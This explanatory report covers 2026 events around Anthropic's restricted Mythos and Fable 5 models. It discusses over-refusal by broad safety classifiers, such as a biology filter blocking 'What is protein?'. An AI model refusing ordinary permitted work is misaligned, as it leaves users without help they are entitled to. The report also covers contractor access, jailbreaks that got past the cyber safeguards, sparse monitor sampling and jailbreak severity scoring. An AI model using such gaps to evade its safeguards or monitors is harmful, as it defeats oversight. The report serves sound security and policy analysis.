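Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a "vendor environment", a system in which a supplier's staff work with Anthropic's models. It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the activity took place on an external development platform and not on the production API, through which customers' software calls the models.

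VKTR pointed out at the time that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access.

### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published a fuller account on 14 August in its second Risk Report, a long assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) both describe an incident from the report that looks very much like the one in April. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and write answers for training models, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. This gave them an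 API key, which works like a password for software that calls a model.

| | Bloomberg, April | Anthropic's Risk Report, August |
|---|---|---|
| People | A small private group, including a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The contractor's own permission and knowledge of naming habits | An API key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From 7 April, and still in use when the story appeared | About two weeks |
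| Other models | Several unreleased ones | Models outside the contractors' assigned work, over several weeks |
| End | Unknown | Within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |

Neither The Next Web nor rud.is identifies these contractors as the group Bloomberg described, so the match is an inference. It is a fairly strong one, because the accounts agree on the month, the kind of supplier and the two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. They differ mainly on how the contractors got in. The two versions could still be compatible, since someone talking to a reporter has good reason to mention a valid login and leave out a stolen key. Two separate incidents would be worse, because two sets of contractors would have reached Mythos Preview in the same month.

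Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. It reported that the contractors had not taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. The vendor's name and the contractors' requests to Mythos Preview are still not public.

### Why checking the partners did not cover this route

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members to use the model, whereas the contractors were suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. People who test or rate a model often need it before customers do, and testers trying to provoke harmful answers may need its filters switched off. A supplier's temporary worker can therefore have earlier and less restricted access than a bank that has signed a contract to use the model.

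There may have been few vendors, but The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where workers judge models' answers, between May 2025 and April 2026. The vendors vetted these workers, and many vendors had weak screening. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Nothing suggests that all 50,000 could access Mythos Preview, but any of them might have looked for a way to do so.

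For those eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons on the platforms, along with the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, had missed the gap because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the forty or so partner companies probably had access. The leak seems to have come from somewhere else, but his argument applies even more strongly to the vendors. Glasswing also left out an obvious defender, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which did not have the model when the story broke (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026).

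### Controls that might have stopped it

Anthropic guards its model weights much more closely than this. Rud.is lists ten controls from the Risk Report, including two-person approval for access to the weights, authorised devices, hourly sign-in for privileged cloud accounts, and monitoring for anomalies. But the contractors needed only to query the model, and similar controls on that kind of access would have had mixed results.

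**Permission for each model.** In Bloomberg's version, anyone with permission to work in the vendor's environment seems to have been able to use any model they could locate there. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) complained that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". That fits this version, in which Anthropic had a rule about who could use Mythos Preview but the system apparently did not enforce it. If the server had checked each account against a list for that model, knowing the model's name would not have been enough to get in. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) recommends, among other measures, making names harder to guess, but that would have been a much weaker defence. Fortune had reported the model's existence before the launch, after a lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

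Under the August version, a list of this kind might have failed. A key normally carries its owner's permissions, so if the labelling platform had to send tasks to Mythos Preview, the server would have accepted the platform's key. Anthropic would have needed to check which worker made each request and whether that worker had a task on that model. Even that check would not have stopped a contractor who was really assigned to Mythos Preview from sharing the access with friends.

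**Short-lived credentials.** The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks. If the key had expired after an hour, they would have had to exploit the flaw again to get each new one. That would have given the vendor more chances to notice, but it would not have been much of a barrier while the flaw remained. Expiry does even less against a contractor with a valid login, who can sign in again. Underhill also recommends just-in-time access, in which people get permission for a task and lose it afterwards. A contractor between assignments would then have had no access to misuse.

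**Managed devices.** A developer can require people to connect from computers that it or the vendor controls. This would have stopped members of the Discord group from using the model on their own machines, even with a copied key. The contractor could still have typed in requests for the others or shown them the answers over a video call. Supplying and managing computers for tens of thousands of temporary workers would be expensive, so a developer might reasonably require them only for the few who need a restricted model.

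**Alerts on unusual use.** A filter for attacks would probably have missed this group, which reportedly chose harmless tasks to avoid detection. An alert based on who was using which model had a better chance. If a labelling account regularly calls a restricted model without being assigned a task on it, that is suspicious even if the account only makes websites. But someone has to monitor for that pattern, and since the news came from outside, either nobody was monitoring or nobody acted on what they saw.

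Sampling makes such a pattern easy to miss. According to Rud.is, Anthropic's monitors checked about 0.02 per cent of the most ordinary kind of internal traffic, or one exchange in 5,000. At that rate, a person who sent 1,000 requests would have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.9998^1000) of having any of them checked. It is unclear whether the vendors' traffic went through these monitors, but checks at that rate would have been nearly useless here.

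**Duties to report.** A contract can oblige a vendor to tell the developer promptly about misuse or a breach. This could be valuable, since Anthropic went about two weeks without knowing of the entry but needed only 90 minutes to respond once it knew. But a vendor can only report what it has noticed. A wider duty on suppliers, to report any leak that revealed how a developer's systems are organised, might have helped earlier. The Mercor breach could then have prompted Anthropic to check what an outsider could reach with that knowledge. It is not publicly known whether Mercor warned Anthropic.

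So setting which models each person may use, with an alert when someone exceeds that permission, would have covered most of both versions. The other controls mainly shorten an intrusion or make it less convenient.

Anthropic has since tightened its security, although it has not tied the changes to this incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Among other things, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor their runs in real time and keep API keys outside the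 test environment. These practices mainly address models that break out of a test, and would do less to stop a person from lending out a login. In August, Anthropic was still working on companion practices for partners using Mythos 5, the successor model.

In a May letter, 35 members of Congress urged the White House's National Cyber Director to set up a voluntary framework for giving vetted defenders early access (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They wanted the framework to clarify how developers secure vendor environments and revoke access after misuse. They also asked for contingency plans in case someone gained unauthorised access to a restricted model, which had reportedly already happened by then.

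### How much harm it did

On the evidence so far, this group probably did little harm. It lost access to the model when Anthropic closed the route, whereas someone who had stolen the weights could have kept using them indefinitely. One of its members said it ran no attacks. That member had an obvious motive to say so, but the group also gave a journalist a demonstration, which people planning an intrusion seldom do. Mosk's counts of exploited flaws did not rise after April, though a few extra attacks might not have shown up in them.

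Lindner drew a much darker conclusion, telling Fortune that if some random Discord forum had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence for this, and it doesn't follow from the group's success, since the group had a contractor to help it. But a hostile state could probably have recruited or placed a contractor as well, and whoever stole the Mercor data had it too. Two weeks would have been plenty of time for an intruder to produce exploits, which it would keep after losing access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found complete, working exploits in the morning.

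This possibility is hard to dismiss because of how the case came to light. The group talked to a reporter, and Anthropic learned of the contractors from an outsider. A spy would have kept quiet, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic wrote that finding the classifier gap on the same platforms pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

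The company may be able to reduce this doubt. It kept transcripts from the feedback platforms, and after discovering the gap it had a model check every message people had sent there for biological misuse. The search found no clearly concerning cases. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is mentions a similar search for hacking requests, or reports whether those transcripts include what the contractors did with the stolen key. A published search of all vendor use of Mythos Preview in April would be much better evidence of whether anyone else got in than the group's assurances are.

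Closing the contractor route would still leave a determined state with other options. Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways to exploit its models. Its current protections are designed to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and it says that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-days.

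## Claude Fable 5: a public model with its cyber abilities blocked

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it hoped to offer models of that strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, it launched two products built on the same new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with its cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers meant to block its hacking abilities while leaving other work, such as programming and financial analysis, largely unaffected. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspended both for part of June because of a US export order.

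In April, Anthropic limited who could send requests to the model. Anyone can now send requests to Fable 5, but Anthropic limits which ones it answers. If the cyber safeguards fail completely, the customer effectively has Mythos 5.

### What happens to a blocked request

If the web shop's tester asks Fable 5 for the script that collects other customers' orders, the classifiers should recognise a request for an exploit and stop Fable 5 from responding. The request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the tester gets a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too. Anthropic uses the same fallback for most questions about biology and chemistry, and for suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

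An attacker gains nothing when Fable 5 passes a suspicious request to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was already on public sale. The block withholds only the abilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test, Opus 4.8 scored about a third lower than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 at least comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases.

Honest users also get a weaker model when the safeguards divert their tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on the Agents' Last Exam test, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch to Opus 4.8 may not explain the whole gap. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0 per cent, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0 per cent.

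Without the notice, a user may blame Fable 5 for a poor answer, or trust a security check that the stronger model never made. At launch, Anthropic gave no such notice to people who wanted help training frontier language models, and quietly gave them worse answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash, after which Anthropic quickly switched these requests to a fallback that users are told about. However, telling users about a block also shows an attacker where the filter lies.

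Anthropic requires all traffic to Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, however customers access them, and this includes Fable 5 on Bedrock. The records help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests and find false alarms. Anthropic promised not to train models on this text, to log every time a person reads it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

A bank or security firm that wants the stronger model must therefore give up zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". At the end of June, Anthropic gave this worry some support by promising to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

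### Four categories of cyber use

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list has four categories, and the table gives two examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known, legitimate users |
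| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Repairing a known flaw; analysing logs after a break-in | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise two of the prohibited activities, evading security software and copying data out of a network. It blocks help with both because attackers use them so often and can do so much harm. Taking malicious software apart to see how it works counts as benign, although an attacker could learn from that too. The categories reflect Anthropic's judgement of whether attackers or defenders gain more from each activity.

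The classifiers block some parts of ordinary security jobs and allow others. Fable 5 should help the web shop's programmer add the missing check to the order page, but it should not write the tester's script that proves the check is missing. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and with what authority. The classifiers mostly lack that information, so they block everyone, and verified-access programmes loosen the blocks for people who can supply it.

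Another approach would be to judge requests more finely by their content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) found inconsistencies in how leading models treated cyber requests, and proposed refusal policies that each organisation could adjust to its risk tolerance. This could make refusals more predictable, but a model still could not distinguish the web shop's tester from a thief by the content of their requests alone.

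### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In the invented example below, a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. It blocks requests that score 70 or more with a narrow margin, and 40 or more with a wide one.

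| Request | In truth | Score | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that locks a hospital's files for ransom | Harmful | 97 | Block | Block |
| Write an exploit for a stranger's online shop | Harmful | 82 | Block | Block |
| Look for flaws in this payment code (the sender stole it) | Harmful | 55 | Allow: missed harm | Block |
| Look for flaws in this payment code (the sender wrote it) | Benign | 55 | Allow | Block: false alarm |
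| List which of our servers the public can reach | Benign | 45 | Allow | Block: false alarm |
| Make the order page check whose order it is | Benign | 20 | Allow | Allow |
| Explain what a firewall does | Benign | 3 | Allow | Allow |

The wide margin blocks the thief with the stolen code, but also two honest users. No threshold can separate the two requests about payment code, because their text is identical, so Anthropic has to either help both senders or refuse both.

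In real traffic, widening the margin causes far more than two false alarms for each extra catch, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million security requests are harmful. A narrow margin might miss 5 per cent of the harmful requests and block 1 per cent of the rest, while a wide one misses 1 per cent and blocks 10 per cent. The wide margin then stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 89,910 more harmless ones, or about 2,250 for each extra catch. That could still be worthwhile if each missed request might help someone shut down a hospital, and the fallback makes false alarms less disruptive.

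According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch. But most sessions presumably have nothing to do with security or biology, so this average is a poor guide to how often the classifiers interrupt security researchers. One security researcher writes in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that the classifiers sent them back to Opus 4.8 just for asking Fable 5 about published research on jailbreaks.

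The most striking false alarms came from the biology filter, which Anthropic had made especially broad. Understanding AI gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of its strictness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 correctly answered 93 per cent of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 per cent when the testers counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. These results are a poor guide to the cyber filter, but they show how much a broad filter can reduce a capable model's usefulness.

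Anthropic can adjust the safeguards after release, and it has both tightened and loosened them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced an extra cyber classifier, trained after Amazon researchers had found a way past the original safeguards. The classifier blocks their method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The biology classifier, after an update, triggers on many fewer benign requests than it did at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

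The margin also gives Anthropic some protection against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the margin, so the answer is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind Anthropic fears most, unlocks a whole class of them.

The safeguards had held up fairly well by the summer. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. In July the safety non-profit FAR.AI tested under identical conditions whether four developers' models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while testers broke those on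 xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own tests because the testers applied one method to competing products.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

Anthropic argues that if many public models can find a flaw in someone's code, Fable 5 should help find it too, so that it can be fixed. But it does not want Fable 5 to find the very complex flaws that normally only top experts find. One of the high-risk uses Anthropic blocks is "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find.

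The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it makes the limit depend on other companies' products. For example, a large program might have 100 flaws that Fable 5 could find without its filters. If other public models can find 60 of them in June, the rule blocks the remaining 40. If a rival releases a model in September that finds 85, the rule then blocks only 15, although neither Fable 5 nor the program has changed. An attacker could then ask either model to find the 25 flaws that no public model would have revealed in June.

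The rule is also hard to apply to a single request. A request to check a program may turn up a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for twenty years, and the request doesn't indicate which, because the user doesn't know either. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate whether other models could have found the flaw. In practice this estimate is a guess based on features such as the flaw's complexity, so the safety margin has to cover the errors.

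Amazon reported that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Finding these flaws was low-risk work under the high-uplift rule, but Anthropic still trained a classifier to block the behaviour. It was working at the time with a government that had just restricted Fable 5 because of that behaviour.

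Anthropic's account leaves out how many attempts the weaker models needed and whether anyone pointed them to the right part of the code. These details could matter a lot, because a model that can confirm a flaw when shown the right twenty lines may never find it in a million lines of code. Similarly, a flaw that costs $10,000 to find with one model and $10 with another counts as "available" in both cases. The word "easily" in Anthropic's definition allows for such differences but doesn't measure them.

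Under this rule, a developer acting alone judges its restrictions against the most permissive capable rival. If Anthropic holds back an ability and another company sells it without filters, the restriction soon protects nobody, and Anthropic has a principled reason as well as a commercial one to drop it. The rival can use the same argument about the next ability that Anthropic releases. Each company may add little risk beyond what is already available, but together they keep increasing what is available, and the rule sets no limit on that increase.

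FAR.AI's results point to another problem, which is that a rival's model might refuse to look for a complex flaw when an honest user asks, but do so for an attacker who spends $300 on breaking its safeguards. The ability is then widely available to attackers but not to most defenders. If Anthropic judges rivals' models only by what they do with their filters working, it will overestimate how much its own block denies attackers. If it judges them by what they do once their safeguards are broken, a competitor's weak filters become a reason to loosen Fable 5's. A developer can avoid this dilemma only if its rivals maintain similarly strong safeguards. FAR.AI released its ranking with a proposed minimum standard, assembled from defences that leading developers already use.

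### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic does not expect to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how much effort a successful prompt takes, so safeguards can still make attacks slow and expensive. But developers and governments will keep receiving reports of new jailbreaks, and they need a way to judge which are minor and which are emergencies.

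With the same early-July list of cyber uses, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Output that significantly speeds up an expert gets the top score of 4. Output that an expert would first have to sort through for errors scores lower.
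- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks for which the same jailbreak works. If it works on only a single vulnerability, it scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill someone who knows the jailbreak needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the jailbreak. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

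The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if a jailbreak has exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if it becomes worse when combined with another jailbreak. The rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then explaining it away, although the developer still has plenty of discretion in choosing the four scores.

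For example, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, the top of the scale. It rates a prompt that produces a common database attack found in ordinary tutorials as CJS-0, the bottom (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Adding the scores can understate the danger of some cases in between. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives experts a major new ability, but only for one type of flaw and after much effort, might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 if it is confidential. One that gives beginners a little help with many tasks at the first attempt might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 if it is public. Yet a foreign intelligence service would much rather have the first. An assessor can raise the level to correct this, but the result then depends on the assessor's judgement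 rather than the sum.

Discoverability also makes a jailbreak's severity score higher if the person who finds it publishes it than if they report it privately. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but it assumes that nobody else has found the same jailbreak and kept quiet.

### The same answer, scored at different times

Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how capability gain changes over time.

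Two of its examples are set in December 2021 and imagine that a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell when no other tool can. The user gains a way into a vast number of servers, and most of their owners don't know they are exposed. The capability gain is high, so an assessor would then score the other three axes. In the third example, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the answer gives an attacker nothing new. Capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

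The model behaves essentially the same way each time, but the tools available to everyone else have changed, so a CJS level means little without the date of the assessment. A jailbreak that lets the model find rare flaws in June may deserve a lower level in December, after two or three competing models can find the same flaws. A level can also rise, because a confidential jailbreak may leak and then score higher for discoverability.

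Log4Shell is an easy example because years separate the two assessments and nobody disputes what scanners can do today. Assessment is harder within days of a discovery, when it is unclear which other models could have produced the same output, as was the case with Amazon's report. Judged by Anthropic's test results, the report's capability gain would have been close to nothing, but Anthropic had not yet published those results when the government acted.

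### Who would measure the baseline

To apply either the high-uplift rule or the CJS scale, someone has to establish what an attacker can already do without the model. That means giving the same task to every widely available model and scanner, with similar effort, and repeating the tests as new ones come out. Anthropic did this for Amazon's report over about two weeks, with its own product's return to the market at stake. Its findings may well be right, but a developer in that position benefits from rating its rivals highly, because a high baseline makes jailbreaks of its own model look less severe and lets it unblock more.

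Outsiders who report jailbreaks already complain about this sort of power. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but contest the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A published scale would at least give reporters a basis for their arguments.

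A government could do the measuring. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. But outsiders can't check an unpublished baseline, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models.

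Independent testers have parts of the answer. FAR.AI measures what it takes to break a model's safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which should make it easier to compare how many harmless requests are refused because of a wide safety margin. Neither measures which flaws each public model can find. ExploitBench comes closer, but it starts by giving the model the flaws.

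Resilient Cyber objects to leaving the scale with the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer to merge it into existing work at a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and several US agencies. Anthropic based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The article points out that organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide what to repair first, although the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The CJS draft has a similar gap, since it would give the same level to a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and a jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems by itself.

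By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's axes. A scale from an industry association has a better chance of wide adoption than one company's draft, but the objection about ownership remains. Developers could also agree on a scale and still lack a shared baseline, so two of them could rate the same jailbreak differently because they had tested different rival models.

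## The June 2026 US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using it or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak. Developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was at the time.

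### From release to recall and back

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the first days after release and found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

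A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

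| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | On general sale | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires licences for foreigners | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick sends a second letter | Still off | Allowed for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Still off | Approved US organisations |
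| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter. In it, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time".

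### When access counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about exports to China, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

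Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that there were grounds for concern about such services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

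The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If an American engineer in Ohio shows controlled technical drawings to a German colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the drawings to Germany. The rule exempts permanent residents but not people on temporary visas. So if using Fable 5 counts as receiving controlled technology, giving that colleague a login is an export to Germany.

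It is doubtful that access to the models counts as an export. The deemed-export rule covers a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt sees the answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens an argument the government could make, that access counts because users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access,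 which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

A more promising argument for the government is that the models' answers are themselves controlled exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible, partly because export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code might fit that definition, and users do receive it. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models without singling out any kind of answer, so it also covered harmless answers, such as help with a spreadsheet.

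Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The legal doubts had made no difference on 12 June, because a company threatened with criminal penalties has to comply with an order first and contest it afterwards.

### Why a limit on foreigners cut off everyone

The web shop's tester in the earlier example reaches Fable 5 through a security product hosted on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic doesn't have the tester's name, and neither the product's maker nor AWS has any reason to know the tester's citizenship. An internet address shows roughly where someone is connecting from, so it can't identify a foreigner in Chicago or an American in Paris.

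The June order was much harder to apply than Anthropic's existing ban on Chinese and Russian customers, because it depended on each person's citizenship or residency status rather than on where a company is based and who owns it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business customers that the order could extend to any internal tool or automated system that sent a foreign employee's request to the model. To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to sort its staff by nationality and report the results. Anthropic had a few hours to do this and said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

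The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that banning their access might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

With more time, Anthropic could have asked for identity documents, as banks do, but nationality would still have been a poor test of who is dangerous. A nationality rule bars a British engineer who protects a hospital, while admitting an American criminal who wants to hold one to ransom. It also does little to stop a foreign intelligence service that can use an American's account. In April, outsiders had gotten into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

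In the second letter, Lutnick dropped this test for Mythos 5. He approved access by organisation, as Anthropic had done for Glasswing from the start, and gave foreign staff the same access as other employees. An organisation can sign a contract, check its employees and answer for what they do. But the government, rather than Anthropic, now decided which organisations qualified.

### The dispute over Amazon's report

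Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the flaws found through the jailbreak as minor and already known. It also said the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models and competitors' models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration.

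The company ran these tests itself, but people outside it had reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, spoke to technical staff involved and also concluded that the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

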